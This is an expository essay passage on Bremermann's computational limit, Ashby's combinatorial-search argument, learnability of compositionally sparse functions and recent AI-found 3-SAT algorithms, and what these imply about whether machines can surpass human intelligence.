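Someone who starts at (0,0), where the value is 1/2, and changes one variable at a time will stay there, because either change lowers the value. Changing both variables together would raise it to 1. Bremermann called a place where no single change brings an improvement a *point of stagnation*.

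He had evolution in mind. If the variables are genes and f measures fitness, a population that changes one gene at a time soon gets stuck. To get further, it may have to change k genes at once, and the number of ways to choose them grows quickly with k. With 1,000 genes there are 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triplets and 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten. For k = 500 the number is close to 10^300, almost as bad as trying every combination. Random mutation doesn't avoid the difficulty, because if each gene changes with probability 1/1,000, a particular pair changes together once in a million trials and a particular triplet once in a billion.

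Bremermann met the same problem in practice. With S. Salaff, who did the programming, he tried to solve systems of linear equations by making small random changes to trial solutions. For well-behaved systems of up to about ten variables, they came close to the answer in a few minutes of machine time, but on other systems the process got trapped. They then combined solutions from different starting points, in imitation of sexual reproduction, without spectacular results. This "mating game" worked well on linear programming problems, which involve minimising a quantity within given limits, when there were four variables or fewer. With eight, the whole population of solutions drifted to one edge of the permitted region and stagnated again.

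Subdivision can still work on Bremermann's function if the parts are the right ones, but finding those parts can take far more trials than solving them. Suppose that 1,000 switches form 500 pairs, that each pair scores according to f, and that the operator sees only the total. With every switch at 0 the total is 250, and any single change lowers it. An operator who knows which switches belong together can try all four settings of each pair and reach the maximum of 500 within 2,000 trials. An operator who doesn't know can find the pairs by changing every possible pair of switches, which is still easy at no more than 499,500 trials. But if the switches work in groups of ten, and the total rises only when all ten in a group change together, there are 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten, of which only 100 are right.

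### Do real problems divide?

Ashby's inference from the brain's success applies only to problems that brains have solved. People may fail at many others because those problems can't be divided, or because nobody has found how to divide them. To be confident about a new problem, one needs some reason to think it has parts.

Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist at MIT, and his colleagues have proposed a general reason why problems can be subdivided. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function *compositionally sparse* if it combines simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, and if the number of these simpler functions grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs d (as d^2 or d^3 does), not exponentially. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property.

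Poggio (2025), with the language model GPT-5 as second author, gives a short version of the proof in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. The proof starts from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the next symbol in any square of the tape depends only on a few symbols and the machine's internal state. One can therefore draw the whole computation as a circuit with a layer for each step and at most three inputs per gate. If the number of steps is polynomial, so is the number of gates.

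The rule that an even number of 400 lamps must be lit is an example. Its cylindrance is 400, but an inspector can check the lamps in pairs, record whether each pair has an even or odd number lit, and then combine the records in pairs in the same way. This takes 399 steps, each relating two inputs to one result, so it replaces one relation among 400 variables with 399 relations among three variables each.

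The theorem supports Ashby's inference. If a brain recognises a face in a fraction of a second, and a computer could imitate what the brain did in polynomial time, then the task can be divided into small parts. But the theorem applies to calculating an answer, and many of Ashby's problems are searches. Suppose each of 1,000 guests must wear one of three colours, and no two guests who know each other may match. A proposed arrangement can be checked two guests at a time, but no known method finds an arrangement in polynomial time for every guest list. Bremermann likewise had difficulty finding the maximum of f, although f itself is trivial to calculate.

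Learners who see only inputs and outputs face another difficulty, because they have to work out the function for themselves. If the function has no special structure, the data they need grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For functions of 1,024 inputs whose output changes no faster than the inputs do, halving the squared error takes 2^513 times as much data, according to the standard formula. If the function is a tree of two-input components, earlier analyses reduce this to about four times as much, but they require a neural network with fewer adjustable parameters than data points. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, removed that requirement by limiting the overall size of the parameters instead of their number. Their guarantee for the same tree requires 2^62 times as much data, or about 5 ×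 10^18. This is far less than 2^513 but still too much to be practical, though they do not know whether their bound is the best possible. They also assume that the components are reasonably smooth and that training finds the network that fits the data best.

That last assumption can fail. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali about one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, no polynomial-time method can learn every function that a small circuit computes. Ciphers are a practical example. A computer encrypts a message in many small steps, but a good cipher is designed to give an attacker who has guessed half the key no sign that half of it is right.

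Some functions are much easier to learn because a learner can build on partial success. In a *staircase function* such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, where each variable is 1 or −1, the first variable has its own effect on the output. Once a learner has detected that variable, it can detect the second, and then the third. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that specialised neural networks can learn such functions in polynomial time.

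A teacher can also supply the missing signals. Danhofer and colleagues argue that a learner can master any efficiently computable function if it gets separate training examples for each small component. For the rule about the 400 lamps, the learner would see the result for each pair as well as the final answer. They suggest that written language often provides such intermediate results, because people write down the steps of their reasoning. Researchers don't yet know how many of the steps a learner has to see.

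## What the argument implies about limits to machine intelligence

Four different claims can look as if they follow from Ashby's argument:

1. No machine can search everything.
2. No machine can match people.
3. No machine can far surpass people.
4. No intelligence, natural or artificial, can exceed the information it receives and processes.

Ashby believed that no machine can search every possibility and that information limits every intelligence. The claim about searching is as well supported as the physics behind it, and it doesn't rule out other methods. The two claims that compare machines with people need separate arguments.

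The claim that machines cannot match people contradicts Ashby's premises, because Bremermann's limit applies to all matter, including brains. A brain and a computer that each weigh 1.4 kilograms have the same ceiling, about 2.8 × 10^50 bits per second. If people can do a task within that ceiling, the limit cannot explain why a machine fails at it. To argue that machines cannot match people, one would also have to assume that brains use a method no machine could copy, and nothing in the limit supports that assumption.

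### The chess machine and its designer

In 1952 Ashby published "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" and discussed the question at a Macy conference, one of a series of meetings on cybernetics in New York. He excluded machines that win by calculating further ahead. If the designer could see only three moves ahead, the machine should also be limited to three and would have to win by better judgement. Ashby thought this was possible if the machine varied its play at random and kept whatever won, in a process similar to natural selection. Julian Bigelow, the engineer who had led construction of John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, questioned whether random variation could take the machine past its designer's limits.

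Bigelow's doubt is partly right. A random source cannot produce a strategy that the machine cannot represent, and the designer decides what the machine can represent. But designers don't know every strategy they have made possible. A program that evaluates positions using 20 adjustable numbers with 1,024 settings each has 2^200 possible strategies, or about 10^60, and its designer can have thought about very few of them.

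The results of games, rather than the random source, determine which of these strategies is selected. A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits, so picking out one strategy from 2^200 on results alone takes at least 127 games, and in practice far more. Working through the strategies in a fixed order would supply variety just as well as chance. Selection can also be much slower than chance. Bremermann mentions an experiment by R. M. Friedberg in which a computer took 1,000 times longer to evolve a very simple program than pure chance would have taken.

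Ashby turned out to be right that a machine could play chess better than its designers. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from random settings and the rules of the game and played millions of games against itself. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, playing at a level none of its designers could reach. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so it won mainly by evaluating positions better.

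AlphaZero also helps to show what the limit on information means. It received almost nothing about chess except the rules, which fit on a few pages, and it became skilled by processing them. A machine can therefore get very far with little outside information in subjects where the answers follow from known rules, such as chess or mathematics.

A machine can't reliably work out facts that don't follow from the information it already has. Suppose a safe has a random 20-bit code and a burglar has learned 12 bits of information about it. However clever the burglar is, the chance of opening the safe on the first try is at most 1 in 2^8, or 1 in 256. Ashby meant this when he said that selection better than chance requires information.

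An intelligence may have received the information it needs to solve a problem long before it meets the problem. Bremermann estimated that human genes hold no more than 10^10 bits, which a child inherits without learning them. By Ashby's figure for the optic nerves, the two eyes deliver that much in under three hours. A machine can likewise start with information from its designers, but nothing restricts it to the amount one person can take in. The principle therefore limits every intelligence, but it does not set the limit at the human level.

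### How much room there is above the brain

We can test whether machines could far surpass people by comparing the physical limit with the processing a brain seems to need. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The report estimates the computing power that would match a brain's abilities and does not measure what neurons do.

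Comparing operations with bits requires a conversion. An operation that combines two 32-bit numbers into a third sends about 100 bits through what Bremermann called channels, so 10^15 operations per second is roughly 10^17 bits per second. Bremermann's limit for a brain's mass is about 3 × 10^33 times higher. An error of a few powers of ten in the conversion would not change the conclusion.

A tighter limit comes from heat. Bremermann cites a result of the physicist Léon Brillouin that, at ordinary temperatures, observing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A brain uses about 20 watts. At body temperature, that is enough for about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, some 70,000 times more than 10^17. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better, and a machine can also use more power. A 65-megawatt data centre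 uses over three million times as much power as a brain.

Existing machines are far below these limits. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that the strongest models could have used more, since the figure covers only most of the models.

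Carlsmith estimates that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 3,200 years, or 160 times a person's first twenty years. Yet if each operation counts as 100 bits, one gram of matter working at Bremermann's rate could do the same processing in 5 × 10^-20 seconds.

Bremermann's limit therefore allows machines to process far more information than the brain does. The method a machine uses determines whether the combinatorial explosion would use up that extra capacity and make it useless.

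| Steps needed for n variables | Gain from 10^33 times the capacity |
|---|---|
| 2^n (exhaustive search) | About 110 more variables |
| 2^(n/2) | About 220 more variables |
| n^3 | 10^11 times as many variables |
| n^2 | 3 × 10^16 times as many variables |

A machine that searched exhaustively would gain very little from being 10^33 times faster than a person. If it could divide a problem into sub-processes, so that the work grew only as the square or cube of the problem's size, it could handle problems far too large for any person. So the argument gives no general reason to think that machines cannot far surpass people, though they might gain little on problems for which no efficient method exists.

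### Bremermann's forecast

Bremermann predicted in 1962 that the speed of future supercomputers alone would not resolve the difficulties of pattern recognition and theorem proving. He wrote that, on questions of principle, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be". He called for "quality", meaning refinements and tricks suited to particular problems.

The recent proof in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a new method for a famous logic problem, is a good test of this. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly as much text as a hundred long novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

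The model cannot have found the algorithm by trying every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^95 different sequences of just 19 tokens, more than Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could get through in the age of the Earth. A proof is far longer than 19 tokens, so the model must have been extremely selective about what it wrote, as Bremermann and Ashby would both have expected.

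But acquiring that selectivity took a great deal of computation. A machine doing a million operations per second, about the best available in 1962, would need three trillion years to do 10^26 operations. Nobody could have trained a model like Claude on it, even with today's methods. Bremermann was right that speed alone would not be enough, but his remark about present-day computers was misleading. Computers have become faster by a factor of roughly 10^12 since 1962, which adds only 40 switches to an exhaustive search but also made much better methods possible.

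It is hard to say how much of the credit for a single proof belongs to methods and how much to computation. To find out, one would have to give the same problem to an older method with the same amount of computing. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the modest training budgets of Claude models in general.

The same article gives figures on what reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, contributes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage, measures how well a model compresses the information in text. In Ashby's terms, it reflects how much of the constraint in text the model has found. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss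 than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning also uses computation, so these figures don't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the amount of computation, but they do show that how a developer trains a model matters a lot.

The record also includes many failures. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes 722 manuscripts in which OpenAI's AI solved 372 open problems. The AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it failed on more than 3,300.

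### The same search space, very different problems

The problem that Claude worked on, 3-SAT, asks whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition names three variables, each either true or false, and is met if at least one of them has the value the condition gives for it. One condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 1,000 variables, there are 2^1000 (about 10^301) ways to fill in the values.

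The number of candidates doesn't determine how hard a problem is, because small changes to the conditions can make the problem much easier while leaving that number the same. If each condition names only two variables, a computer can solve the problem in time proportional to the length of the list of conditions. If each condition says that an odd number of its three variables are true, a computer can eliminate the variables one at a time, as with ordinary simultaneous equations. For 1,000 variables and as many conditions, this takes about a billion steps.

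Even for 3-SAT, exhaustive search was never the best method. Before October 2026, the best general algorithm took about 1.307^n steps for n variables, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. At one bit per step, Bremermann's total of 10^93 bits would suffice for about 800 variables, compared with 308 for exhaustive search. But the number of steps still grew exponentially, and most researchers expected that to remain true of any algorithm for 3-SAT. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi formalized this expectation as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps.

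OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a smaller factor, it is 2 to the power of

C × n × (log log n) / √(log n)

where C is a constant. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the algorithm beats 2^(cn) however small c is. It still takes far longer than any fixed power of n. Anthropic also proved a running time below every such exponential, and both algorithms can count the solutions as well as find out whether there are any.

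The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Taking C as 1 and using base-2 logarithms, it equals 1 when n is 2^16, one half when n is 2^256, and about 0.31 when n is 2^1024. On these assumptions, the formula drops below the old 1.307^n only at about 10^168 variables, many more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate the real threshold, which is even higher. The faster of the algorithm's two versions stops searching exhaustively only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (a clause is one of the conditions), so the algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits into a computer's memory. Szeider's calculation does not cover Anthropic's algorithm. Researchers have since simplified the proof, and Cook (2026) reported another simpler version in late November in *An elementary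 refutation of ETH*, but a simpler proof need not give a faster program.

The result doesn't carry over to every hard search problem either. 3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. So does the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether some route through a set of cities is shorter than a given length. One can translate this problem into 3-SAT, but the translation needs so many extra variables that using the new algorithm is no faster. According to Computational Complexity, the best methods for it still take roughly 2^n steps. Many other results about how hard problems are assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They have lost that support but may still be true.

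Ashby's arithmetic about arbitrary criteria also still holds. A 3-SAT problem with 400 variables and 1,700 clauses takes only about 49,000 bits to write down, whereas an arbitrary criterion on 400 lamps takes 2^400 bits, and no algorithm can use a rule that is too long to read. The refutation does show the risk of inferring that a problem needs exponential time just because nobody has found a faster algorithm.

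### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill used the combinatorial explosion to explain why artificial intelligence had disappointed its supporters. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the British work, had asked him to survey the field. He argued that programs did well on small, artificial problems and failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. He thought the programs that did succeed owed their success largely to human knowledge about the particular problem.

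Lighthill had a good case against the general-purpose programs of his day. But researchers in the field already knew about the combinatorial explosion, and much of their work was on ways to avoid it.

A chess program that uses alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than another move already considered. With the moves in the best order, this cuts the 6.6 × 10^11 sequences of the earlier four-move example to about 1.6 million, and the program always chooses a move as good as the one a full search would choose. The saving relies on the logic of two-player games and needs no expert knowledge of chess. AlphaZero later learned by playing against itself much of the judgement that earlier programmers had supplied by hand. Lighthill was right that simple search fails because of the combinatorial explosion, but he underestimated what machines could do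 without human guidance.

### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any machine learning method. Her task is to find a program, within a given length, that behaves appropriately in new situations slightly more often than chance. They argue that no efficient method can do this in general. If one existed, it could be used to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no such program predicts much better than chance. That problem is known to be at least as hard as every problem in NP.

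Their conclusion is about making a human-like system. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but a program that runs quickly may still be very hard to find. They do not rely on Bremermann's limit, although they share Ashby's concern that the number of possible situations grows exponentially.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples could follow almost any pattern a short program can produce. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, which may be much easier to learn. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely, showing that behaviour fitting the definition is hard to learn, and considering the biases of actual learning systems, which find some patterns much more readily than others.

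Guerzhoy's objection seems right, and it resembles the qualification that Ashby's fourth premise needs. Ashby's physiologist faces 10^300,000 bits only if the retina could be wired in any way at all, and van Rooij's engineer faces an intractable problem only if the data could be almost as varied. Human behaviour may still be hard to learn, since the objection only reveals a gap in the proof that it is.

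The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that makes random choices, solves every problem in NP, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT take much longer than polynomial time. But the refutation leaves less reason to read "intractable" in the theorem as meaning that running time must grow exponentially.
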